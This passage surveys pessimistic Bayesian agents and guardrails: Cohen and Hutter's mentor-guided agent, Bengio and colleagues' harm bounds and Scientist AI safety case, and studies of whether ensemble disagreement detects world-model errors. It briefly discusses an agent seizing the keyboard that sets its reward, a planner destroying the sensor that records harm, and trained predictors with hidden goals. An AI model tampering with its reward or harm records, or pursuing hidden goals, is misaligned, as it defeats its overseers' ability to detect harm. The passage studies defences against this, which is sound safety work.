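Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, defined an idealised agent on these lines. Its hypotheses are world models that may depend on the agent's entire history, so the agent need never see the same situation twice. At each step, it ranks the models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value across the models it kept, as in RAMBO's game. A policy's value is its discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For the cart, β works as follows:

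| β | Models kept | Choice between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | A | 2.5 m/s |
| 0.9995 | A and B | 1.5 m/s |
| 0.99999999 | A, B and C | 1.5 m/s |

An agent that is "95% pessimistic" therefore drives the cart at 2.5 m/s. The agent heeds B only if β is above 0.999. The last setting admits C, but it would also admit equally long models that add a crash at 1.2 m/s or any other untried speed, and the agent would avoid those speeds too. Any β from just above 0.999 to about 0.99999997 keeps B and drops C. Someone who doesn't already know the weights has no obvious way to find that range, even though it looks wide enough.

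A purely pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new and so would rarely learn anything new. Cohen and Hutter therefore gave it a mentor, which could be a human or a policy known to be safe. The agent also keeps a weighted set of hypotheses about how the mentor behaves, and at each step it decides as follows whether to hand over:

1. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, each with a probability equal to its posterior weight.
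2. It works out *X*, the value that this mentor would achieve in this world.
3. It works out *Y*, the best worst-case value that it can achieve by itself.
4. It draws a random positive number *Z* and lets the mentor choose the action if *X* > *Y* + *Z*. It also does so whenever *Y* is zero.

If *X* is 0.8, *Y* is 0.6 and *Z* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent hands over to the mentor with a probability of 10%. The agent is more likely to hand over when the mentor might improve more on its cautious plan. Unlike an agent that hands over whenever its models disagree, this agent doesn't hand over when the disagreement offers no prospect of a better result.

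Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of handing over falls to zero. The proof relies on the fact that, as data accumulate, the predictions of every kept model converge on the truth for the course of action that the agent and mentor actually follow. The agent therefore learns what the mentor's way of acting is worth, even under pessimism, and can match that value by itself. The convergence doesn't extend to actions that nobody takes, so the predictions of A and B for 2.5 m/s can differ forever if every run stays below 2 m/s.

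The agent can outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however high β is. Cohen and Hutter expect a larger advantage over human mentors, arguing informally that people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain.

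These results describe what happens in the long run, but not how long it takes. Cohen and Hutter point out that the usual guarantees on total losses during learning are impossible in such general worlds, because a world can contain traps that the agent cannot escape, whatever it learns later.

### Why it avoids events that have never happened

The main safety result concerns any event *E* that has not yet happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. The designers don't have to describe *E*, or even be able to recognise it. It only has to be simple enough for models in the agent's set to detect. Let μ be the true world, and let μ<sub>*E*</sub> be a model that matches μ exactly until *E* happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Over the agent's whole lifetime, the probability that it never causes *E* for the first time is at least

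1 − (1 − β) / *w*(μ<sub>*E*</sub>)

where *w*(μ<sub>*E*</sub>) is the prior weight of μ<sub>*E*</sub>. The guarantee doesn't cover actions that the mentor chooses. But if the mentor can be trusted not to cause *E*, the event will probably never happen.

The proof compares the weights of the true model, μ, and μ<sub>*E*</sub>. The two models make the same predictions until *E* happens, so the data can't change the ratio of their weights before then. The weight of μ is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value, so the weight of μ<sub>*E*</sub> is also unlikely to fall far before *E*. If β is high enough, the models that the agent leaves out have too little combined weight to include μ<sub>*E*</sub>. An action that causes *E* then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent either takes a better action or, if every action has a worst-case value of zero, hands over to the mentor.

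B can serve as μ<sub>*E*</sub> for the cart. It triples a stopping distance of at least 2 m, so with 5 m of free floor it predicts a crash at every speed above 2 m/s. Suppose A is true, *E* is "the cart goes faster than 2 m/s" and a crash ends all reward. For a guarantee of 95%, 1 − β must be at most 0.05 × 0.001, so β must be at least about 0.99995. A β of 0.9995 guarantees only 49%, although the agent would still keep B, because runs below 2 m/s can't shift weight from B to A. The guarantee is lower because the formula has to allow for data that temporarily mislead the agent, and the cart's records contain none.

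Whether the model is a serious rival or an obstacle depends on whether wheels really do slip. For every simple, unprecedented event *E*, the proof relies on a model that adds a disaster at exactly that point, even if there is no reason to think *E* is bad. Most of these models are contrived rivals like C. They allow the agent to avoid catastrophes that nobody thought of, so if β is low enough to drop C, the guarantee no longer covers events that take as many bits to describe as C's exception does.

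Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, then using the resulting posterior as the new prior. This raises the true model's weight by eliminating models that predicted badly. It doesn't help a rival that agrees with the true model about everything the mentor does, so if the mentor never exceeds 2 m/s, B's weight stays at about 0.001.

All these guarantees assume that the true world is one of the agent's hypotheses, an assumption MIRI's researchers called unrealistic. Cohen and Hutter reply that the set can include every world model a computer program could express, which would make it large enough for the assumption to be harmless. But nobody can compute the weights for such a set. The agent can compute them for a small set, but that set may leave out the true world, and changing β cannot add it. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as a template for practical approximations,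 and say it is tractable only when the set of models is very simple.

### The committee member whom the others outvote

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to build a guardrail, a check that accepts or rejects actions proposed by another system. The paper introduces the idea with a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory of the world that fits the data equally well, and one of the theories is right, but nobody knows which. Each member estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm.

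Taking the highest estimate guarantees that the probability of harm is not underestimated, because one of the committee's members is correct. Averaging the estimates gives no such guarantee, since the correct member may be in the minority. If nine members put the probability of harm at 1% and the tenth puts it at 90%, the average is 9.9%. A guardrail with a limit of 10% would then allow the action even if the tenth member is correct and the true probability is 90%.

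Real hypotheses aren't equally credible, so the average and the maximum both have to take account of their weights. For the cart, the weighted average of the three models' predictions puts the chance of a crash at 2.5 m/s at 0.1%, whereas the worst case over A and B puts it at 100%. With the scoring from the PETS example, where a crash carries a penalty of *c*, the average still favours slowing down to 1.5 m/s once *c* is above about 1,000. Averaging therefore already takes some account of B, provided the penalty reflects how bad a crash is and the weights can be trusted. The case for the maximum is strongest when people have little confidence in a figure like 0.1%.

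### Bounds for independent and for dependent data

Bengio and colleagues proved two kinds of bound on the probability of harm under the unknown true theory. The first assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. In that case, the posterior weight of the true theory approaches 1. The guardrail looks for the theory τ̃ with the largest product of weight and predicted harm:

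τ̃ = argmax<sub>τ</sub> *w*(τ | *D*) *h*(τ)

where *h*(τ) is the probability of harm that τ predicts for the action. After some finite number of observations, *h*(τ̃) is never below the true probability *h*(τ\*).

In the proof, once the true theory τ\* has the highest weight, *w*(τ\*)*h*(τ̃) is at least *w*(τ̃)*h*(τ̃), which is at least *w*(τ\*)*h*(τ\*) because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing by *w*(τ\*) shows that *h*(τ̃) is at least *h*(τ\*). The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough.

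The result also requires every two theories to predict different distributions of observations. The cart example doesn't meet this condition if nobody ever records a run above 2 m/s, because A and B then predict exactly the same records. The true theory may therefore never become the most probable, and the rule can badly underestimate the risk if B is true. If A gives a crash at 2.5 m/s zero probability, B has the largest product and the rule gives a risk of 100%. But if A gives it a 1% probability because the floor might be wet, A's product is 0.01 and B's is 0.001, so the rule uses A and gives a risk of 1%.

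The second kind of bound drops both requirements, so observations may depend on one another and on the agent's actions, as they usually do when an agent plans. The true theory may never reach the highest weight, but for any δ, the probability is at least 1 − δ that its weight never falls below δ times its prior.

Bengio and colleagues explain this by treating one divided by the true theory's weight as the price of a stock. On average, this price doesn't rise. If it had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20 times its starting value, someone could profit on average by buying at the start and selling at that point, so the chance can be at most 5%.

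The simplest bound that follows is too weak to use. It divides the largest product of weight and harm by δ times the prior of the true theory. If B is true and δ is 0.05, the divisor is about 0.00005. For an ordinary run to which A gives a 1-in-10,000 chance of a crash, the bound is then about 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

A better bound comes from restricting the theories. The guardrail ranks them by posterior weight and keeps each one that holds at least a share α of the total weight ranked at or above it:

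keep theory *i* if *w*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ α × (sum of the weights of *i* and every theory ranked above it)

If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is in this set at every step. Whenever the set contains the true theory, the true probability of harm is at most the highest probability that any theory in the set predicts. The set contains only the top theory when α is 1 and grows as α gets smaller, but it is always finite.

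In the cart example, B has about 0.001 of the total weight of the theories ranked at or above it, and C has 0.00000003. If B is true, a guarantee at 95% confidence needs an α below 0.05 × 0.001, or about 0.00005. The set then contains A and B but not C, and the guardrail blocks the run at 2.5 m/s. If C were true, α would have to be below 0.0000000015. Nobody can calculate the right α from the data, because it depends on the prior weight of the true theory, and nobody knows which theory is true. In simulations by Bengio and colleagues, a guardrail with a very low α blocked almost every action.

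Cohen and Hutter's β and this α can select different models from the same weights. Suppose the set contains 100,000 models like C, each with a crash at a different speed. Together they outweigh B about three to one, so the agent would have to include most of them to reach a β of 0.9995. The α rule applies to each model's own share, so an α of 0.00005 still excludes them all.

The result reverses if B's weight is divided among 1,000 versions with slightly different slipping speeds. An α of 0.00005 then excludes every version, even though their total weight is unchanged. A β of 0.9995 includes roughly half of them. A developer who relies on α therefore has to lower it when the hypotheses are split more finely.

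Both kinds of bound still hold only if the true theory has some prior weight. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin where the only theories with any weight are that it favours heads by some amount and that it favours tails by the same amount. However long the tosses continue, each theory will repeatedly come close to certainty and then lose almost all its weight. Whenever either theory is close to certainty, a guardrail would place great confidence in a false theory.

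### When the record of harm stops being accurate

A guardrail has to learn what counts as harm from data produced by some process that records harm. Bengio and colleagues describe two theories that fit these data equally well and differ on only one point. In one, the data show harm when harm has occurred, and in the other, they show harm when the process has recorded it.

As long as the recording works, no observation can favour one theory over the other. If it fails, the data will match the second theory. Suppose a bumper switch records the cart's crashes, and the planner finds a route on which a shelf tears the switch off before the cart hits the wall. The record shows no crash, as the second theory predicted, so the first theory loses weight, perhaps sharply. A system that simply picks the best-fitting theory will then choose the wrong one, just when the difference starts to matter.

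A guardrail that keeps both theories can act before that. As α approaches zero, the probability that the set contains both theories while the recording has not failed approaches 1. If the first theory also counts tampering with the record as harm, the guardrail can reject the first action that would tamper with it. This protection depends on preventing the first failure, because the first theory may drop out of the set afterward.

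Cohen and Hutter made a similar argument about rewards. An agent might consider two models of its reward, one in which it is whatever number someone types at a certain keyboard, and another in which it is how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent has a reason to seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models would expect little reward from this, because under the second the operators would be displeased. Cohen and Hutter call the argument informal and ask for more rigour before anyone takes comfort from it.

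In both cases the agent doesn't need to know which theory is right. That makes them good examples for the Bayesian view, because more data of the same kind wouldn't settle the question. But the set still has to include the theory that protects people, with a weight above the cut-off.

### From worst cases to averages in the Scientist AI programme

These bounds are part of a larger programme. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes its aim as a trustworthy AI that is not an agent, which he calls the Scientist AI. He set up the nonprofit LawZero to develop it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks (2025)* gives an earlier account of the programme and proposes that the system should stay uncertain about how the world works and what people intend, and should act conservatively because of that uncertainty. According to the paper, this requires advances in efficient Bayesian machine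 learning.

The most detailed version so far is a safety case from July 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that estimates the posterior probability of statements written in ordinary language. Its hypotheses are causal models of any length, and their prior weight falls exponentially with the length of their description. As in the earlier work, the set of hypotheses must contain a correct model. Bengio and colleagues argue that it does, because a language rich enough to include all computer programs can express every known scientific theory.

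The predictor learns from records that distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it treats claims as things to explain rather than as facts. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers on the world. A separate guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it. The guardrail blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*, by at least a set threshold. The paper also calls this threshold α, but it is unrelated to the share α of 2024.

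This guardrail relies on one averaged estimate and doesn't look for the worst plausible theory. Applied to the cart, it might or might not heed B. Suppose that the alternative is a run at 1.5 m/s, and that A gives both speeds the same small chance of a crash from ordinary causes:

| Ordinary chance of a crash | Averaged chance at 2.5 m/s | Rise in the odds | Rise in the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
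| 1 in 10,000 | 0.11% | Nearly elevenfold | 2.4 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1% | About 10% | 0.09 |

B adds the same 0.1 percentage points in both rows. A threshold of 1 would stop the cart in the first row but let it go in the second, where B's added risk is small compared with everyday risks.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, if the predictor converges on the posterior, it will rarely be confident where the posterior is not. They also recommend adding safety margins for the remaining error and withholding answers when that error could be large. But a predictor that put the cart's risk at 0.1% would pass any such test, because the posterior also gives 0.1%.

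The main theorem of the safety case deals with a different danger, that training might produce a predictor with hidden goals. It bounds the probability of a dangerous predictor by the product of two quantities. The first is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors, before training, among those with about the same error, and the second is the factor by which training can increase that fraction. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small, because serious harm would take many coordinated false reassurances and training never rewards those. They haven't yet established this for any specific scenario.

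The theorem does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data, or whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary for the public, also excludes one-off honest mistakes. A cart hitting the wall because nobody recorded a run above 2 m/s would be such a mistake. The worst-case bounds of 2024 are therefore still the more relevant part of the programme for unfamiliar states.

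### Finding a cautious hypothesis quickly

All these rules assume that someone can find the most cautious hypothesis while the agent waits to act. That is easy with three models, but a set containing every possible program is too large to check one by one, so a guardrail has to search or sample it.

Sampling by weight alone is slow. To have a 95% chance of drawing B at least once, a guardrail would need about 3,000 samples from the cart's posterior. Bengio and colleagues listed the problem as open in 2024 and suggested training a neural network to produce hypotheses directly, so that most of the work happens before the agent has to decide. They also suggested sampling at a low "temperature", which concentrates the samples on the best candidates. For example, the network could draw each hypothesis with a probability proportional to

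( *w*(*h*) × harm predicted by *h* )<sup>1/*T*</sup>

where *T* is the temperature. If A gives a crash at 2.5 m/s a chance of 1 in 10,000, B accounts for about 91% of the samples at a *T* of 1 and 99% at a *T* of 0.5, while C almost never appears. But this finds the theory with the largest product, as the bound for independent data requires. The bound for dependent data needs the set of theories above the cut-off, and Bengio and colleagues say that approximating this set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

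They also suggest making the hypotheses smaller. A complete theory of the world is too large to handle, but people considering a risky decision think in partial stories about what could go wrong. For example, "The wheels might slip above 2 m/s" leaves out nearly everything else about the workshop. When they wrote, nobody had derived a bound that needed only partial stories, but such a bound might also remove the requirement that a single hypothesis be right about everything.

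The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues includes a trained model, the Explainer, that could help with such a search. It proposes a few unobserved statements relevant to a question. For the cart, it might propose that the wheels lose their grip at high speed. The predictor then estimates how likely each statement is, and the system averages its answers over several sets of proposals. To find a cautious hypothesis, the system would have to look for the plausible proposal that makes the plan most dangerous. The published design doesn't do this, and Bengio and colleagues leave the efficient approximation of the posterior to future work.

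A method for screening requests to language models comes closer to that kind of search, though it uses no world model. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction (2026)* starts from ARBITER, which writes out the strongest plausible harmless and harmful readings of a request, then judges which the request supports better. Writing all this out delays every decision, so the new method trains a model to carry out the same three stages in its internal representations and reconstructs the text only when someone asks for it. ARBITER always generates a cautious hypothesis but acts on it only when the evidence favours it. The same comparison, applied to the cart's records, would favour A.

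## Whether disagreement appears where the model is wrong

The safeguard only works if the rivals' predictions differ when the agent's own model is wrong. Sceptics' strongest objection is that models cannot disagree about something none of them represents. Suppose someone spills oil on the workshop floor and the planner then proposes an ordinary run at 1.5 m/s. If speed is the only input, A, B and C all predict a stop after 1.125 m, because that is the recorded stopping distance at that speed. They would make the same prediction with or without the oil. Sceptics conclude that an agent should rely on errors it has observed, or on models that represent more of the world.

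At 2.5 m/s the input is unfamiliar, so models that fit the records can predict different results. On the oily floor at 1.5 m/s, the input is familiar, but the rule linking it to the result has changed. Statisticians call a change in the inputs covariate shift and a change in the rule concept shift.

### A block on a slippery floor

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, ran the most direct test so far of whether disagreement tracks physical error. They used Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. Their world model, DINO-WM, predicts image features rather than images. A pretrained, frozen vision network turns each camera frame into these features, which are a long list of numbers. A smaller network, the predictor, takes the features of the last three frames, the pusher's position and velocity, and the actions, and predicts the features of the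 next frame. The predictor must infer everything about the block from the image features.

Khan and Šiljak trained three predictors of the same design on resampled recordings and measured how much their predictions differed. A small difference in features could correspond to a large or a small difference in the block's final position, so they also trained a probe, a small network that estimates the block's position from the features. They compared that estimate with the simulator's record to get the error in pixels. The picture is 512 pixels wide, and the block is 120 pixels across.

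In the live tests, the probe was typically off by 4.8 pixels, while the predictors were typically off by 7.9. To account for the probe's error, Khan and Šiljak paired every run in which something changed with an otherwise identical run in which nothing did. Correcting for the probe's bias made the main effect larger.

They also distinguished two ways of using the predictors. When imagining ahead, the predictors get one real frame and a list of actions, then feed their own predictions back in, as a planner does when it compares plans. When monitoring, they predict a single step from the last three real frames. If the floor turns slippery halfway through a run, only monitoring can reveal it, because an imagined run has the same inputs with or without the change and so produces the same predictions and the same disagreement.

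On the normal floor, disagreement was a fair guide to how hard the next step was to predict. Its rank correlation with physical error was 0.56, where 1 means the two put all cases in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. Some of that correlation arose because a moving block is harder to predict, but it was still 0.41 with the block's motion held fixed. In imagined runs, the correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15. By step 50, in runs with a lot of contact between pusher and block, it was between 0.1 and 0.2.

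The next table shows the monitoring results when the physics changed. Each figure is a ratio to its value in the same run without the change, and "observed error" is the gap between the predicted features and those of the actual frame.

| Change | Physical error | Observed error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor turns slippery | × 2.79 | × 2.08 | × 0.77 |
| Pusher starts to grip the block | × 1.45 | × 1.30 | × 1.07 |
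| Something shoves the block 80 pixels | × 11.2 | × 5.08 | × 1.00 |

The shove figures are from the step when the shove happened, before the predictors had seen a frame showing it. Two steps later, with the moved block in view, disagreement was × 0.74, below the × 0.77 figure. A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement to × 1.13, more than any of the physical changes did.

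An alarm set to go off in 5% of unchanged runs went off in only 2% of runs on the slippery floor and 3% of runs after the shove. The block's motion doesn't explain these low rates. Disagreement usually rose when the block moved more, but on the slippery floor disagreement fell even though the block moved almost twice as far per step.

Disagreement gave only a weak warning even when Khan and Šiljak gave the predictors action sequences unlike those in the recordings. As in the cart's run at 2.5 m/s, the unfamiliar part was an input that the predictors received. After ten imagined steps, physical error was 2.6 times as high as with familiar actions, but disagreement was only 1.2 times as high. By step 50, disagreement was lower than with familiar actions.

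### Why the predictors missed the change

To test whether the frozen features contained any trace of the slippery floor, Khan and Šiljak trained a classifier on the same three-frame windows that the predictors receive. Given one window from each kind of floor, it would pick out the slippery one 77% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They caution that it may have relied on the block's different path rather than on the slipping itself, but either way the features carried some sign of the change.

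They then altered the predictors' input. In one version, they replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current frame, which removed all evidence of motion. In another, they took the earlier frames from a different run. On the slippery floor, removing the motion raised the three predictors' errors by only 2% to 3%, and the error of the published DINO-WM model fell slightly. Frames from a different run raised errors by 6% to 65% across the tests, and disagreement by about a quarter. The predictors were therefore using the earlier frames, but they made almost no use of how the block had moved between them. They needed that information to tell that the block was sliding, and they wrongly predicted that it would stop.

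The training data did little to make them learn it. On the normal floor the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current frame and the action nearly determine the next frame. Every recording also had the same friction.

Khan and Šiljak argue that a more diverse ensemble would not help. Different starting weights change how a model extrapolates from the information it uses, but they can't supply information that no member uses. They prefer predictors that infer the current physics from recent history. A legged robot already does this, estimating friction and load from about half a second of its own movement.

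The argument is convincing for models that differ only by chance, but weaker for models trained to disagree, because that training can change which information a model uses. With the pictures of digits and vehicles, it led a second model to learn the vehicles, which ordinary networks ignore. The block's motion is redundant in the Push-T recordings, as the vehicles were in those pictures, so a similar reward for disagreement might produce a predictor that uses the motion. However, success with classifiers depended heavily on the unlabelled data and the network.

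A rival can also be useful when its predictions don't change with the world. Model B predicts a slip at 2.5 m/s whether or not the floor is slippery, and its disagreement with A is enough to hold back the plan. Khan and Šiljak measured whether disagreement rises after the world has changed, but a check on plans before they run may only need one rival that predicts what could go wrong. The oily floor is harder for such a check. A rival that predicted a long slide on every run at 1.5 m/s would contradict the records, so the rival would have to include oil as a rare event instead, and the agent would then need a reason to take that event seriously.

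The study is also limited to one task, one world model and a simulator without randomness. The three predictors were trained for about 5% as many steps as the published model, which could affect how often an alarm goes off. The shorter training probably doesn't explain why they neglect motion, since the published model does too. Khan and Šiljak don't claim that earlier methods such as MOPO and MOReL fail, since those used measured positions and speeds instead of image features.

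### Agreement in long imagined runs

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (*Biased Dreams*, 2026) found a different way that disagreement can fail to reveal errors. They used four simulated control tasks to study the type of world model used in Dreamer, which learns a compact description of camera images. They measured uncertainty as the disagreement among five small networks, a method similar to Plan2Explore's.

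When a 50-step imagined run started from an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first. It soon fell to the level seen in familiar states, but the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The imagined run had drifted back to states that were common in training, where the networks agree, while the simulated robot carrying out the same actions was in a different state. The models also overestimated rewards in these runs, probably because a trained robot does well in the common states.

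A rule that stops at the first uncertain step, like MOReL's, could still stop a run at the early peak in disagreement. It would not stop the runs that started from familiar states, where disagreement stayed low throughout even though errors also accumulated. Berger and colleagues chose their unfamiliar starting states by looking for high disagreement, so the early peak is not evidence that an ensemble detects every unfamiliar state. They suspect that the problem comes from how these models represent the world, and that better uncertainty estimates alone would not fix it.

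The drift back to familiar states does not seem to happen in every case. In Khan and Šiljak's imagined runs, disagreement kept rising over 50 steps but stopped matching the errors. Berger and colleagues also ran an ensemble that used measured joint positions and speeds, and an unfamiliar start led to unstable predictions and high disagreement. This fits the better results of the 2018 and 2020 planners, which used such measurements.

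Separately trained networks can also agree because their predictions drift towards the same average. Kang, Setlur and colleagues studied this on eight datasets of images and text in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023). As inputs became less like the training data, predictions often approached the constant that would minimise average training error if the network ignored its input. For networks that predict the cart's stopping distance from camera images, that constant would be about the average of the recorded distances, 0.58 m. If the view at 2.5 m/s were different enough from the training images, every network might predict a stop after 0.58 m, and the ensemble would approve the run. Kang and colleagues found exceptions and don't claim to know exactly when the drift occurs.

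### An audit of several world models

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) reports more mixed results. One part of the audit used five predictors for a simulated running robot, built on frozen image features much like those of DINO-WM. While the robot followed its usual policy, disagreement among the predictors had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the error in the predicted features. Under random actions, the correlation was 0.027, which is indistinguishable from zero.

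Disagreement tracked error more closely in two other kinds of world model, which were tested on cases that varied both the starting states and the actions. The correlation was 0.776 for three TD-MPC2-type models and 0.417 for three LeWorldModel-type models. Distance from the training data alone had lower correlations with error, at 0.521 and 0.140. Adding that distance to the disagreement score had slightly improved the ranking for the first five predictors, but it slightly worsened the ranking for both of these types. Vakalis therefore recommends disagreement as the default way to rank a model's errors, but warns that it is informative only near the training data.

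Most of these correlations concern errors in a model's own features, and Vakalis also showed that such errors can be misleading. Vakalis made the same brief change to the robot's actions in the simulator and in the model, then compared the effects on the robot's speed five steps later. In three LeWorldModel models, the features as a whole changed in roughly the right direction, but the part that encoded speed changed in a direction almost unrelated to the true effect, and by about twice as much as it should have. Predicting no effect on speed would have been more accurate. A safeguard that compares rival models by their features could therefore approve a plan even when the models' predictions of its effect on the task are badly wrong.

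### Errors observed after a step

In the Push-T tests, the gap between the prediction and the next real frame rose with every change in the table. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) builds a safety filter on this kind of error and compares it with UNISafe, a filter by Seo and colleagues that overrides a robot's actions when an ensemble disagrees too much.

In the first test, a simulated car entered a zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The ensemble's disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle, and a map of the disagreement showed no noticeable difference between the zone and its surroundings. The observed error jumped as soon as the car entered the zone, and with the new filter, the car avoided the obstacle.

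The filter turns past errors into a margin for the next prediction. At step *t* it measures the distance *e*<sub>*t*</sub> between the predicted state and the state inferred from the new camera image. It then draws a ball around the next predicted state and judges the proposed action by the least safe state in that ball. The radius is the (1 − α<sub>*t*</sub>) quantile of the errors so far, up to a fixed maximum, and a method called adaptive conformal inference updates α<sub>*t*</sub>:

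α<sub>*t*+1</sub> = α<sub>*t*</sub> + λ(α − miss<sub>*t*</sub>)

Here miss<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and α is the target share of misses. Cao and Bansal set α to 0.2 and λ to 0.05, so each miss lowers α<sub>*t*</sub> by 0.04 and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01. One miss could therefore move the radius from the 80th to the 84th percentile of past errors. The filter starts with the maximum radius, so it is most cautious before it has any error data.

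The statistical guarantee is modest. With the settings for the simulated robot arm, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the error exceeds the radius in at most a fraction 0.3 + 17/*T* of *T* steps, which is 47% for a run of 100 steps. The guarantee also assumes that the run resembles the ones used for calibration, and a filter can break this assumption by steering the robot somewhere new. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) makes the same point about alarms based on ensemble disagreement.

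The practical results are better than the guarantee. Cao and Bansal tested the filters on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed movements that had originally failed and checked which filters prevented the failure. When the arm jerked the tomato out suddenly, UNISafe and the new filter both prevented many failures, so the ensemble responded to an unfamiliar action. When the world model received old camera images, the new filter still prevented many failures, twice as many as the best of the other filters.

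An ensemble can disagree too little on a simple task, but in a complicated simulated task with a robot arm, UNISafe's ensemble disagreed so often that the arm kept retreating and stalled. Even so, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate when Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model's timing or inputs.

Observed error can also miss changes in the environment. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight kinds of detector, including ensemble disagreement and the error of a learned model's predictions, on a simulated moon lander. Delayed observations and changes in how the lander responded to its controls remained hard to detect.

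The more basic limit, which Khan and Šiljak acknowledge, is that the error is known only after the step, while a planner needs a warning before it. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot whose model has lost track of a hidden obstacle. The robot finds out too late to stop.

A model's error can become visible too late to act on. Model A predicts that the cart slows by 1 m/s every second when it brakes. Suppose that at 2.5 m/s the wheels slip and the cart slows only a third as fast. After one second of braking, it has travelled 2.33 m instead of the 2 m that A predicts. The error is easy to see by then, but the cart needs about 7 m more to stop and has only 2.67 m of floor left.

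Observed error works well when harm builds up gradually and the agent can still change course, as the simulated car could. If an action can't be undone, the agent needs a warning before it acts. The two signals can also work together. If the agent already has B among its rivals, it can tell which model to believe from a slightly long stop on a test run with plenty of floor. An agent with only A would learn from the same stop that A is wrong, but not what to expect at higher speeds.

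### Doubt learned from experience

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, propose a warning that needs neither an ensemble nor an observed result. In their Lucid World Model (unrelated to LUCID, the adversarial method for robots), each prediction comes with a number they call doubt:

*u* = *W*/(*W* + *S*)

*S* is the amount of evidence behind the prediction and *W* is a constant, usually 2. In the ideal case, *S* counts how often the agent has taken this action in this state. The doubt is 1 if the agent has never done so and 0.2 after eight times. A network can't keep such a count for every case, so training pulls *S* towards zero everywhere, and the recorded data keep it higher where they exist. By the same formula, the standard Dreamer model treats every prediction as if it had 198 observations behind it.

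The model multiplies the trust in successive imagined steps, so doubt about one step carries over to all later ones. Two steps with a doubt of 0.4 leave about 37% trust in everything that follows. An imagined run therefore does not regain trust by drifting back to familiar states, which addresses the problem Berger and colleagues found.

Wen and colleagues tested the idea on four world models in a maze, after opening a room that had been sealed during training. The table shows how reliably each measure scored views of the new room above familiar ones. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and a score below 0.5 means the new room usually scored as more familiar than the rest.

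| World model | Learned doubt | Ensemble disagreement | Observed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

The observed error did no better than chance on any of the models. The new room had the same kind of walls as the rest of the maze, so the next image was probably easy to predict even though the layout was new. This is a reason not to rely on observed error alone, especially when it is measured in pixels.

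Learned doubt also raised an alarm before each of 20 falls by a simulated running robot, while a common measure of how spread out the same predictions were raised none. In a single pair of runs through a maze with a repainted dead end, an agent that turned back when doubt stayed high reached its goal in 190 steps, compared with 362 for the same agent without that rule. In Crafter, a survival game, using trust to choose between plans reduced deaths only from 4.08 to 3.80 per thousand steps.

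None of these tests changed friction or any other physical law. The theory suggests that doubt would not reflect such a change, because it depends on how often the agent has met a state and action, and an invisible film of oil does not alter that count. For the cart, doubt should be high at 2.5 m/s and low at 1.5 m/s, with or without oil. It would be a useful warning about the fast run, but unlike a rival model, it would not show that the danger is a slip.

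### The missing test of rivals trained to disagree

Khan and Šiljak, Berger and colleagues, and Vakalis all used ensembles whose members differ by chance. Their results are strong evidence against relying on such ensembles with camera-based world models. These results don't show whether deliberately built rivals would do better, and no published experiment seems to have applied the same physical test to such rivals.

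The closest work is *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, by Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025). They trained several value functions, which estimate future reward, to fit data from a normal simulator. On data from simulators with altered physics, they instead trained each function to miss the target it would normally learn. If the functions then disagreed about data from the environment where the robot would work, the developers would widen the range of simulated physics and train further before deploying it. They report that the method reliably detected unfamiliar conditions on simulated robots and a four-legged robot.

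This supports the idea that training can make disagreement respond to changed physics, but it doesn't test rival world models, because value functions predict how good the future will be rather than what will happen. The developers also have to choose which physical properties to vary, so a hazard they didn't think of may go undetected. And because the reward pushes each function away from its own target rather than away from the other functions, several could go wrong in the same direction.

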